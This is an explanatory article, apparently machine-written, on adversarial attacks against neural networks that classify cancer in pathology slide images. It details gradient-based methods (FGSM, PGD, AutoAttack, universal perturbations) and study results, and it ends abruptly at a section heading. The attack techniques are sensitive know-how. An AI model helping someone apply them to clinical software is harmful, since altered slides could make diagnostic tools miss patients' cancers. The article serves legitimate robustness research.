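# Adversarial attacks on convolutional neural networks that classify cancer from digitised pathology slides

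## How a neural network classifies a pathology slide, and what an adversarial attack does to it

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by examining thin slices of stained tissue under a microscope. Scanners that turn a whole glass slide into a digital image arrived in the 1990s, and software can now search such an image for cancer, sort a tumour into subtypes or estimate a patient's risk. Much of this software uses convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which learn from labelled examples to recognise patterns in images. An adversarial attack is a change to the image, usually too small for a person to notice, calculated to make the network give a wrong answer.

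### From stained tissue to a result

Laboratory staff fix the tissue in formalin, embed it in paraffin wax, slice it thinly and stain it with two dyes. Haematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin turns most of the rest pink. A scanner then photographs the slide, typically at 40× magnification, with each pixel covering about 0.25 micrometres of tissue, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for ArteraAI Breast, a program that estimates the risk that a breast cancer will spread. The resulting whole-slide image can measure 100,000 by 100,000 pixels (Srinidhi, Ciga and Martel, 2019, *Deep neural network models for computational histopathology*). That is ten billion pixels, far too many for a CNN to process at once, so the software first cuts the image into small square tiles.

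Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues used a fairly typical version of the procedure in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (2022), where they trained networks to tell apart subtypes of kidney and stomach cancer. They cut each slide into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels at 0.5 micrometres per pixel, so each tile showed a square of tissue about a quarter of a millimetre wide. A ten-billion-pixel scan reduced to that resolution would yield about 9,500 tiles if tissue filled the whole slide. They used an edge detector to remove blank and blurry tiles, which contain few sharp edges, and drew 100 of the remaining tiles at random from each slide. Tile sizes differ between studies. In *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (2026), for example, the tiles start at 448 pixels at 40× and are shrunk to 224 pixels before they reach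 the network.

Many pipelines next normalise colour, because laboratories stain with different strengths and scanners record colour differently. The same tissue can look pinker in one hospital than in another. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues used the Macenko method, which estimates how much of each pixel's colour comes from each dye and then redraws the tile in reference colours. Matzko, Kucukgoz and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* that better pretrained networks could make this step obsolete, and some recent studies skip it.

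The CNN then gives each tile a score for each possible answer. For kidney cancer, each tile gets three scores, one each for the clear cell, papillary and chromophobe subtypes. The aggregation step combines the tiles into one result for the slide, which Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues did by averaging the tile scores. In training, they gave every tile the label of its slide, including tiles that may have held no tumour, because a pathology report identifies a patient's cancer but not which tiles show it. Many newer systems combine features instead of scores. Features are the hundreds or thousands of numbers with which a network summarises each tile, and the aggregator can learn to give some tiles more weight than others.

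How the slide's score is used depends on the product. Galen Second Read, made by Ibex Medical Analytics and cleared by the FDA (2025), rechecks prostate biopsies that a pathologist has already read as benign. The software first measures how much tissue the scan contains and how much of it is out of focus. If both values fall within set limits, it computes a cancer score and compares it with a fixed threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the pathologist gets an alert with a heatmap of the suspicious areas and may accept it, reject it or order more tests. Otherwise the software produces no further output.

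Under this arrangement, a pathologist can dismiss a false alarm, but a falsely low score triggers no alert, so the benign diagnosis stands. Pathologists evidently dismiss false alarms often. Matzko and colleagues describe a study of the product in which 1,733 of 4,385 cases first read as benign triggered an alert, and only 128 needed a revised diagnosis. Errors are more serious where software decides who gets a further test. MSIntuit, from the French company Owkin, screens bowel cancer slides for signs of a DNA-repair defect so that laboratories can run fewer molecular tests. A patient whom it wrongly screens out could miss the test.

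### Inside the network

A convolution slides a filter, which is a small grid of numbers called weights, across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. For example, a three-by-three filter might have −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right. The products cancel out over an even patch of pink, but their sum is large at a vertical boundary, such as the edge of a nucleus. The network uses the same nine weights at every position, so the filter responds to such an edge anywhere in the image. Later layers apply more filters to the outputs of earlier ones, combining edges into shapes and textures. ResNet-50, the CNN that pathology researchers have most often used as a standard, has 50 layers and about 25 million weights.

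Training sets these weights by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The loss is about 0.11 if the network gives the correct subtype a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the probability is 0.1. The gradient measures how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. Training adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples.

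An attacker can use the same calculation to make the network's answer worse. The attacker holds the weights fixed, uses the gradient to find how the loss would change if each *pixel* value rose slightly, and then shifts the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

A vision transformer (ViT) instead splits the tile into blocks, often 16 by 16 pixels, so a tile of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 blocks. It turns each block into a list of numbers, then repeatedly updates each list with a weighted mix of all the others. The weights, known as attention, depend on the content of the blocks. Because each block draws on all the others, distant corners of the tile can influence each other from the first layer, whereas in a CNN information spreads outward from small neighbourhoods, layer by layer.

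### Where CNNs are still in use

Transformers now dominate among pathology foundation models, the large networks that developers pretrain on many slides so that others can reuse their features. *A Survey of Pathology Foundation Model* (Xiong, Chen and Sung, 2025) compared 27 of them. Only one, REMEDIS, used a plain CNN to extract features from tiles, and another, CTransPath, combined convolutions with a transformer. The 12 tile encoders in *MOSAIC* (2026) included a ResNet-50 as the CNN reference.

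Products in hospitals change more slowly, because developers may have to seek clearance again if they alter a cleared device. Galen Second Read is a deep CNN, and Matzko and colleagues list Paige Prostate 1.0 as another. MSIntuit extracts its features with a ResNet-50. The review *Artificial intelligence in prostate biopsy* describes most current systems for detecting prostate cancer as deep learning systems, particularly CNNs.

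Researchers also still use CNNs to study smaller structures. *Mitosis Detection in the Wild* (Aubreville, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 competition to find dividing cells in tumours and to sort normal divisions from abnormal ones. Of the 14 ranked teams in the detection task, five used the YOLO family of object detectors and four used versions of U-Net, both convolutional in their original designs. In the sorting task, the top two entries adapted transformers. ConvNeXt V2, a modernised CNN, came third with a balanced accuracy (the average of the hit rates for the two classes) of 0.900, against the winner's 0.908. *Solutions for Mitotic Figure Detection and Atypical Classification in MIDOG 2025* (2025), by one of the competing teams, reports that ConvNeXt models beat the ViT the team tried. So a hospital that buys a slide classifier in 2026 may well be buying a CNN, even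 though a research group starting afresh would probably choose a transformer.

### What counts as an adversarial attack

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, give the standard definition. Let x be the image, y its correct label and f the network. An attacker looks for a perturbation δ, a set of small numbers, one to add to each pixel value, that makes the network's answer wrong, f(x + δ) ≠ y, while keeping the distance between x and x + δ within a limit ε. The limit is meant to preserve the image's meaning for a person.

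An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance, for example by trying to make the network classify a clear cell tumour as papillary rather than chromophobe. Targeted attacks are usually harder, but the distinction disappears when there are only two classes, such as cancer and benign.

Attackers also differ in how much of the system they can access. In a white-box attack, they have the network's weights and can compute gradients exactly. Black-box attackers, who lack the weights, must either send images to the system and learn from its outputs, or build a substitute network and hope that a perturbation made on it also works on the original. Many pathology classifiers allow an intermediate case because they place a small trained aggregator on top of a frozen, publicly available feature extractor. An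 outsider may therefore have most of the network without any access to the hospital's copy.

Several other problems resemble adversarial attacks and need keeping apart from them:

- **Data poisoning** happens during training. Someone tampers with the training images or labels, and the network learns the wrong thing. An adversarial attack leaves the network as it is and alters the image that comes in.
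- **Faked tissue content** means adding a tumour to the image or painting one out. A pathologist who looked at the altered image would be misled too, whereas an adversarial perturbation leaves the visible diagnosis in place.
- **Ordinary noise** comes from blur, dust, uneven stain and differences between scanners. Nobody chose it to mislead the network.

Ordinary variation can still cause many errors, so a wrong answer does not prove that there was an attack. Matzko and colleagues note that MSIntuit performed worse when its developers left out a check for blurry regions, although pathologists could not see the blur. In the 2025 competition, Aubreville and colleagues found that about 20% of detections were false in the areas pathologists usually choose for counting dividing cells, and 60% in areas full of lookalikes.

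A computed perturbation differs from random noise because its changes are coordinated to push the network's score in one direction. A colour tile of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. In a rough model, a tiny change to any one value shifts the score by the same amount, upward for some values and downward for others. If an attacker moves every value in the harmful direction, the effects add up to 150,528 times that amount. If random noise moves the values equally far, most of the effects cancel and the typical total is only about 388 times that amount, the square root of the number of values. Real networks are not this simple, but Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed essentially this explanation, that networks respond almost linearly to small changes, and Dong and colleagues still list it among the main accounts of why the attacks work.

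Christian Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in 2013, in networks that classified everyday photographs. In 2014 Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy published a fast way to compute them. Researchers began studying attacks on medical images in 2018, and Samuel Finlayson and colleagues wrote about the subject in *Science* in 2019. Work on pathology began in about 2020, and in 2022 Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues wrote that there were still very few studies of it.

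### Attack strength and pixel scales

The limit ε, or attack strength, is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. It applies to each value separately, so the attacker may change every pixel in the tile.

The size of ε can only be interpreted if the scale of the colour values is known. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, called a grey level even in colour images, while most neural network software divides by 255 and works from 0 to 1. Multiplying by 255 converts the second scale to the first, so an ε of 0.0015 is 0.38 of a grey level. The table gives this conversion for the attack strengths that Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues used, and for two other values for comparison.

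| ε, scale 0 to 1 | ε, scale 0 to 255 | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 0.06 | "Low" strength |
| 0.00075 | 0.19 | "Medium" strength |
| 0.0015 | 0.38 | "High" strength |
| 0.0039 | 1 | Smallest change an ordinary image file can store |
| 0.19 | 48 | Noise computed on a CNN becomes visible |

The last figure is rough, since it comes from a single doctor who judged altered versions of three tiles. Even so, the gap between 0.38 and 48 grey levels is so wide that nobody would expect to see the "high" attack by eye.

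The fourth row matters in practice because saving an image in an ordinary 8-bit file rounds each value to the nearest grey level, which erases any perturbation smaller than half a level. Attacks at the three listed strengths change the decimal numbers that the software passes to the network after opening the file. An attacker who can only replace image files needs an ε of at least 0.0039, more than two and a half times the "high" setting.

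Some programs rescale pixel values a second time before the image enters the network, by subtracting an average and dividing by a measure of spread. The same ε corresponds to a different change in the image on this third scale, so comparing ε values between papers that do not state their scale is unreliable.

### Measuring the damage

Accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly. It depends on the threshold at which a score counts as positive, and it can be misleadingly high when one class is rare.

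AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two cancers score 0.9 and 0.8 and two benign slides score 0.3 and 0.2. The cancer scores higher in all four pairs of a cancer and a benign slide, so the AUROC is 1, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

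An attack can push the AUROC below 0.5, the value expected from guessing, because the attacker knows or can estimate the right answer for each image and can lower the scores of cancers and raise those of benign slides. If the cancers in the example now score 0.4 and 0.3 and the benign slides 0.7 and 0.6, every benign slide scores higher than every cancer and the AUROC is 0. In the stomach cancer experiment of Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues, the strongest attack reduced the CNN's AUROC from 0.782 to 0.000. Such figures come from tests in which the attacker alters every image. If only some of a hospital's slides were altered, the overall AUROC would fall less, but the patients whose slides were altered would be no better off.

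AUROC can also miss damage altogether. Halving all four of the original scores leaves their order perfect, but with a threshold of 0.5 the software now misses both cancers. Matzko and colleagues report that MSIntuit's developers considered AUROC "not relevant to clinical practice" for this sort of reason and preferred measures taken at a fixed threshold, such as sensitivity, the share of true cases that the software finds. A harmless-looking change in preparation can expose the same weakness. *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* reports that correcting the tile size and colour settings of an earlier run barely changed the internal results but did change the hospital results that depended on a threshold.

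Attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the network's answer changes. Studies disagree about which images to count. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 tiles correctly, and an attack makes it misclassify 45 of those 90 without changing its answers on the other ten tiles. The success rate is 45% if all tiles are counted, or 50% if only the tiles it first classified correctly are counted, and accuracy falls from 90% to 45%. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues counted any changed answer as a success, which can include wrong answers that the attack corrected. They also measured success rate by tile but AUROC by patient, so a success rate of 50% in their results does not mean that half the patients would get a wrong diagnosis.

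## White-box attacks: using the network's own gradients

A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can calculate how each pixel value affects the network's output. In a CNN that detects whether a tile contains tumour, the last layer produces a raw score z, called a logit. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the logit into a probability. A logit of 0 gives a tumour probability of 0.5, and a logit of 2 gives 0.88.

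### Why tiny changes are enough

Suppose first that the logit is a linear function of the pixels, so that the network multiplies each value by a weight of its own and adds up the products. Let the weights for the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour tile all be about 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative, with pixel values on the scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who may change each value by at most ε = 0.0015 lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. Each change lowers the logit by only 0.000015. Together they lower it by

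150,528 × 0.01 × 0.0015 ≈ 2.26

The logit falls from 2 to −0.26 and the tumour probability from 0.88 to 0.44, so at a threshold of 0.5 the tile now counts as benign.

Changes of the same size in random directions would typically shift the logit by only √150,528 × 0.01 × 0.0015, or about 0.006, and the probability by less than 0.001. Random noise would need a size of about 0.58, more than half the distance from black to white, to shift the logit as much as the computed changes do.

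*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) puts the argument in general form. With n pixel values, weights of average size m and a limit of ε on each change, an attacker can move a linear score by ε × m × n. The possible shift in the score therefore grows with n, even though the limit on each change stays the same. In the paper's test on a purely linear classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s, an ε of 0.25, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. That ε is far larger than 0.0015, but the digit images have only 784 pixels, and a pathology tile has 192 times as many values.

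A CNN is not linear, so the gradient takes the place of the weights, and it describes each pixel's effect only near the current image. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this was close enough because designers, to make training easier, choose components that behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and contradicted it, finding that the networks behaved less linearly along the direction of an attack than along a random direction. The sum above is therefore a rough guide to how small effects accumulate, and it does not explain why the gradients are as large as they are.

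### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues turned the linear argument into an attack:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here x is the tile, y its correct label, L the loss and ∇L the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. The attack takes four operations:

1. The attacker runs the tile through the network and computes the loss for the correct label.
2. Backpropagation, the procedure that supplies the gradients for training, carries the calculation back to the pixels.
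3. The attacker keeps only the sign of each gradient, +1 where a higher value would raise the loss and −1 where a lower one would.
4. The attacker multiplies the signs by ε, adds them to the tile and cuts off any value that has left the permitted range.

Three values with gradients of 0.02, −0.001 and 0.007 change by +ε, −ε and +ε. The step ignores the sizes of the gradients because the limit applies to each value separately, so leaving the second value unchanged, though its gradient is the smallest, would not allow a bigger change to the first. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired wrong label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

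### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Because the gradient changes as the image changes, a direction that was right at the start may be wrong partway through. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. Π stands for projection, which moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. Suppose a pixel value starts at 0.6000, with ε = 0.0015 and α = 0.0006. The attacker first adds a small random offset, which might bring it to 0.6003. Two upward steps take it to 0.6015, the limit. A third would take it to 0.6021, so projection puts it back at 0.6015. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step takes it down to 0.6009. The attack updates all 150,528 values at once, often for 20 to 100 rounds.

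*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard test. The researchers restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several handwritten digits and small photographs. The runs ended at different perturbations, but the final losses were nearly the same. The researchers conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would do much better, but later work showed that this was too optimistic.

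The extra steps can matter a great deal. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, attacked a ResNet-50 that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. At an ε of 1/255, the fast gradient sign method reduced its accuracy from 87.6% to 30.0%, and PGD with 20 steps reduced it to 0.4%. (They rescaled pixel values to run from −1 to 1, so this ε is half a grey level if they applied it on that scale, and one grey level if they applied it before rescaling.)

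A test that uses only the one-step method can therefore make a network look safer than it is. *How Good is my Histopathology Vision-Language Foundation Model?* (2025) used that method on pathology models that link images with text. Accuracy hardly changed at an ε of 0.01 and fell by up to 14% at 0.1 and 20% at 0.3. These figures are best treated as lower bounds on the damage an attacker could do at each ε.

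### Four ways to limit a perturbation

The limit on the change to each pixel value, called L∞, is one of four in common use. The others restrict the number of changed values (L0), the sum of the sizes of the changes (L1) or the square root of the sum of their squares (L2), which is ordinary geometric distance. Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021), in *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, attacked a breast tumour classifier under all four limits, after converting L0, L1 and L2 into proportions or averages so that they did not depend on tile size. The table shows all four measures for an image of four values, which an attacker has changed by 3, 0, −4 and 0 grey levels. The last column shows how Foote and colleagues kept an attack within each limit.

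| Limit | Total for the example | As a proportion or average | How the attack stays within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 2 values changed | 50% | Change only the pixels with the largest gradients |
| L1 | 7 | 1.75 | Shrink the whole perturbation |
| L2 | 5 | 2.5 | Shrink the whole perturbation |
| L∞ | 4 | Not applicable | Cut off each change at the limit |

The choice of limit affects the kind of noise. In the linear example, an attacker under an L∞ limit moves every value by the full ε. Noise values from real attacks also tend to cluster at +ε and −ε, as in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025). Under an L2 limit, the best attack changes each value in proportion to its weight. Under an L1 limit, it changes only the most influential value until that value reaches black or white, then moves to the next.

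Ma and colleagues describe L∞ as the most common choice because it fits human perception, but it does so only loosely. Shifting a tile sideways by one pixel alters thousands of values and produces a large change under any of the four measures, although no pathologist would read the tile differently.

### The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, AutoAttack and AdvDrop

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also attacked kidney tiles with three methods that differ from plain PGD. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, whereas PGD searches for the most damaging one within a given ε. The attack, described by Croce and Hein (2019) in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, first treats the boundary between two classes as flat near the current image. Under an L∞ limit, the distance to a flat boundary is the gap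 between the two class scores divided by the sum of the absolute gradients of that gap. For the linear example this is 2/1,505, or about 0.0013, so any larger ε is enough to flip the tile. The attack then moves the image slightly past the estimated boundary, while biasing the step towards the original image. If the answer has changed, it moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and repeats the process to find a closer crossing. One run shows how many tiles would survive at every ε, and the user doesn't have to choose a step size.

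AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed it because PGD often fails for reasons unrelated to robustness. One reason is a badly chosen step size, so their version starts with a step of 2ε and halves it whenever progress stalls, resuming from the best image so far. PGD can also fail when a network gives the correct class a probability of almost exactly 1, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD can't tell which way to change the image. A second version of PGD therefore uses a loss built from the ratios of differences between logits, which does not shrink in this way. The other two attacks are the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack and Square Attack, a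 black-box method. On more than 50 published models that were supposed to be robust, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers reported for all but two, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. The ratio loss needs at least three classes, so anyone testing a detector with only two, cancer and benign, has to replace it.

*AdvDrop* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) removes detail from an image instead of adding noise. Like JPEG compression, it splits the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, expresses each block as a mixture of coarse and fine wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. Coarser rounding loses more detail. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the attack replaces its abrupt jumps with a smooth curve, then uses gradients to decide which patterns to round more coarsely. Here ε limits the coarseness of the rounding, not the change in pixel values,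 so its values, such as 20, 60 or 100, are not comparable with a pixel-based ε such as 0.0015. On 2,000 everyday photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly, AdvDrop changed the classification of 98.6% at ε = 20 and all of them at ε = 100.

### An attack on a breast tumour classifier

Foote and colleagues described their 2021 study as the first systematic evaluation of a pathology model with adversarial attacks. They used breast tissue from PanNuke, a public collection of tiles with individually labelled cells. Each tile was 224 by 224 pixels at 0.25 micrometres per pixel. They labelled a tile positive if it contained at least five tumour cells and negative if it contained none, which gave 1,157 positive and 878 negative tiles. The network was a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, pretrained on everyday photographs. It performed well by the usual standards, with a mean accuracy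 of 89% and an AUROC of 0.96 over five runs of threefold cross-validation. In each run, the network was trained on two thirds of the tiles and tested on the remaining third, and this was repeated until every third had been tested.

They then attacked it with a variant of PGD that follows the gradient itself instead of its sign. The attack stops once the label has flipped with enough confidence, or after a set number of steps. Every attack succeeded, even under tight limits. With the L∞ limit, a maximum change of 0.5 was enough. Foote and colleagues call this the smallest change that alters a stored pixel value, so they evidently used a scale from 0 to 255, where 0.5 rounds up to the next grey level. On a scale from 0 to 1, it is about 0.002. With the L0 limit, the attack worked consistently when it changed only 20% of the pixels, about 10,000 of the 50,176 in a tile.

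Those attacks computed a new perturbation for each tile. Foote and colleagues also computed a universal perturbation, a single pattern to add to any tile. They went through the positive training tiles one at a time, adjusting the pattern after each one to raise the loss. The finished pattern fooled the network on 619 of 702 positive training tiles (88.2%). It also fooled the network on 319 of 376 positive test tiles (84.8%), none of which they had used to make the pattern. The network had classified all 376 correctly before the pattern was added. An attacker can prepare such a pattern in advance and add it to a new patient's tiles without further computation. Foote and colleagues designed this pattern only to make tumour look like non-tumour, and did not test whether one pattern could cause errors in both directions.

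In a test of whether the attacks would also mislead a person, a pathologist twice labelled 20 tumour tiles and their attacked copies without knowing the recorded labels. The tiles were chosen because the network had classified every original correctly and every attacked copy wrongly. The pathologist found tumour in 17 of the 20 originals in the first round and 18 in the second, and in 18 of the attacked copies both times.

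This is good evidence that the attacks affected the network far more than they affected this pathologist, but it does not rule out a small effect on people. Even if the pathologist had given the same answer for all 20 pairs, the true rate of changed diagnoses could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. The totals could also hide changes that cancelled out, such as one tumour tile newly missed and another newly found. Since every tile contained tumour, the test could not show whether an attack makes pathologists see tumour in healthy tissue. The pathologist was also not asked to spot the altered images, which is a different task from diagnosing them. Another pathologist might do better or worse at either task.

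### Explanations for the vulnerability

Many small effects can add up in any image with many pixels. Researchers have proposed additional reasons why medical classifiers in particular are so easy to fool, but have tested these explanations mostly on images other than pathology slides.

One explanation is that CNNs rely on fine texture that people ignore. According to Dong and colleagues, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that networks learn "non-robust features", patterns that help to predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. Training a network only for accuracy does not penalise the use of these features. Ma and colleagues add that medical images are rich in biological texture, which gives the attacker larger areas where small changes have a strong effect. They concede that this is only part of the explanation, since many everyday photographs also have complex textures.

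Duan and colleagues found that removing the finest patterns from photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly reduced its accuracy from 100% to 86.5%, while removing the coarsest patterns reduced it to 30%. The network therefore depended mainly on coarse structure, but it needed fine detail to classify 13.5% of the photographs correctly.

The evidence from pathology tiles for the texture explanation is indirect. Foote and colleagues plotted the features from the network's second-last layer in two dimensions and found that attacked tumour tiles moved close to the real non-tumour tiles. They take this as a sign that the perturbation imitates the other class and does more than disrupt the classification with noise. Some movement was inevitable, though, because the last layer classifies tiles from those features. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues compared the noise computed on a ResNet and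 on a ViT. The ViT's noise followed the borders of its blocks, while the ResNet's had no clear spatial order. They suggest that ViTs pick up less low-level detail, such as lines and edges, and are therefore less sensitive to fine noise. A direct test would remove fine texture from the training tiles and check whether the network becomes harder to attack. AdvDrop comes closest, since it changed the ResNet's classification of more than half of the kidney tiles by discarding detail, but it uses gradients to choose the detail whose removal does the most damage.

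Ma and colleagues also point to steep gradients. They plotted the loss as they moved away from an image in two harmful directions, and found that it climbed sharply around medical images but stayed nearly flat around everyday photographs. Their networks were ResNet-50s trained on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and images of skin lesions. PGD with an ε of 1/255 reduced accuracy to 0%, from 91.0% on the retinal images and 94.0% on the X-rays. They write that attacks on everyday photographs often need an ε above 8/255.

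That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The figure for photographs refers to targeted attacks, which are usually harder, while Ma and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on networks with only two classes. Their other results show that the number of classes matters. When they trained networks to sort chest X-rays into two, three or four classes and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method at an ε of 0.3/255, accuracy fell to 16.3%, 10.1% and 3.0%. *How Good is my Histopathology Vision-Language Foundation Model?* likewise reports larger losses on tasks with more classes, such as cancer subtyping.

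Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues measured gradients on pathology tiles and found them consistently smaller in the ViT than in the more vulnerable ResNet. In the linear example, halving the gradients would halve the shift in the logit to 1.13, and the tile would keep its correct label. The measurement supports a link between gradient size and vulnerability, but it doesn't show whether pathology tiles produce steeper gradients than everyday photographs, because it compares two kinds of network on the same tiles.

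Ma and colleagues attribute the steep gradients mainly to oversized networks. They argue that hospitals' tasks are simple compared with sorting photographs into a thousand categories, and that when a network has far more capacity than its task needs, its loss can change abruptly from one image to the next. Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, tested this on chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal scans with five CNNs, ranging from a simple five-layer network to ResNet-50. All five had similar accuracy before the attack. On chest X-rays, PGD with an ε of 1 (apparently in grey levels) left the five-layer network 88.4% accurate and ResNet-50 0.8% accurate.

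The difference is large, but Rodriguez and colleagues reported it at the attack strength where it was widest. Size may not be the cause, because the five-layer network also differs from the ResNets in design. On skin lesions, ResNet-50 kept slightly more accuracy under PGD (43.6%) than ResNet-20 did (38.2%), so a larger ResNet was not always less robust.

In the closest test on pathology tiles, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues compared a ResNet with BiT, a similar CNN with more parameters and more pretraining. On kidney tiles, BiT was more vulnerable to some attacks and less vulnerable to others. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained to resist attacks need more capacity than ordinary ones. A small network, as Rodriguez and colleagues recommend, may therefore be safer for a developer who takes no other measures against attacks, but their evidence comes from other kinds of medical image.

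### Saliency maps before and after an attack

Developers often check a classifier with a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence the answer. The simplest kind shows the size of the gradient at each pixel, which a white-box attacker also computes. A popular alternative, Grad-CAM, uses gradients at the last convolutional layer and gives a coarser map.

In the study by Foote and colleagues, the maps emphasised tumour cells before the attack. The emphasis moved away from those cells when an attack made the network miss a tumour, and towards non-tumour cells when an attack made it detect a tumour that was not there. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues used Grad-CAM and found that their ResNet's map usually highlighted one region of the tile before the attack. Afterwards, the highlighted area spread over much larger and possibly irrelevant parts of the tile, and it spread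 further as ε increased. The ViT's maps did not visibly change. Ma and colleagues found that the emphasis in medical images moved from the lesion to regions irrelevant to the diagnosis, while in a photograph of a cat it moved only from the ear to the face.

An unchanged map does not guarantee that the answer is right, since some of the ResNet-50 maps that Rodriguez and colleagues produced hardly changed under attack. Nor does a convincing map of a clean image show that a network is robust. Maps of the network used by Foote and colleagues highlighted tumour cells, but every attack on it succeeded. One reason is that a map shows which pixels influence the network, but not which features in those pixels it uses. The same area would be highlighted whether the network responded to the shape of a nucleus or to a faint texture inside it.

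Another reason follows from the arithmetic at the start of this section. Suppose 5% of the values in a tile, those on the tumour cells, have gradients of 0.05, and the other 95% have gradients of 0.008. On a map, the tumour cells would look bright against a dim background. Yet an attacker who changes every value by the same ε would get about three quarters of the total effect from the background, because it contains far more pixels.

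## Accuracy loss in kidney and stomach cancer subtyping

Foote and colleagues counted the tiles misclassified under attack, but doctors act on a result for the whole patient. In 2022, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy per patient. They attacked two CNNs and a vision transformer (ViT), then tested whether training on attacked tiles would protect the models.

### Patients, slides and networks

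In both tasks, the network sorts tumours into subtypes after a pathologist has found cancer. The kidney subtypes are clear cell, papillary and chromophobe. The stomach subtypes are intestinal, whose cells form glands, and diffuse, whose cells spread through the tissue singly or in small groups. The training slides came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public American collection, and covered 897 kidney patients and 191 stomach patients. The test slides came from other hospitals and covered 249 kidney patients from Aachen, Germany, and 249 stomach patients from Bern, Switzerland. The researchers left out stomach tumours of mixed or uncertain subtype, which made the stomach task somewhat easier than routine diagnosis.

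The main CNN was a ResNet-50. BiT, the other CNN, has a similar design but more parameters, and was pretrained on more images. For each slide, the software averaged the scores of 100 randomly chosen tiles. The researchers repeated every experiment five times with different random seeds and reported the mean.

Without an attack, the ResNet and the ViT performed almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.960 and 0.958 on kidney slides and 0.782 and 0.768 on stomach slides. A difference under attack therefore can't be explained by one network already being the better classifier.

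### The ResNet under attack

The main experiment used projected gradient descent (PGD) at three strengths. The ε values below are almost certainly on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, for reasons given later.

| AUROC by patient | No attack | ε = 0.00025 | ε = 0.00075 | ε = 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney, ResNet | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| Kidney, ViT | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| Stomach, ResNet | 0.782 | 0.380 | 0.029 | 0.000 |

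The weakest attack hardly affected the ResNet's kidney results, but it lowered the stomach AUROC below 0.5, the value expected from guessing. The strongest attack lowered it to zero.

An AUROC of zero means the ranking is fully reversed. PGD can reverse the ranking because it pushes every tile away from its slide's label. Suppose the tiles of a diffuse tumour have an average "diffuse" score of 0.60, and those of an intestinal tumour 0.45. If the attack lowers every score on the diffuse slide and raises every score on the intestinal slide by 0.15, the averages become 0.45 and 0.60, and the intestinal tumour now ranks as more likely to be diffuse.

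Averaging the tile scores does not cancel the errors, because all 100 errors on a slide are in the same direction. If each tile's score instead moved up or down by 0.15 at random, the average of 100 tiles would typically move by only 0.015, and the two patients would keep their order.

The attacked stomach slides carry more information about the subtype than the originals do, because the attacker used the correct label to compute the noise. Reversing the ranking of the attacked slides would give an AUROC of 1.000, whereas the ResNet achieved 0.782 on clean slides.

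### Why the stomach results fell further

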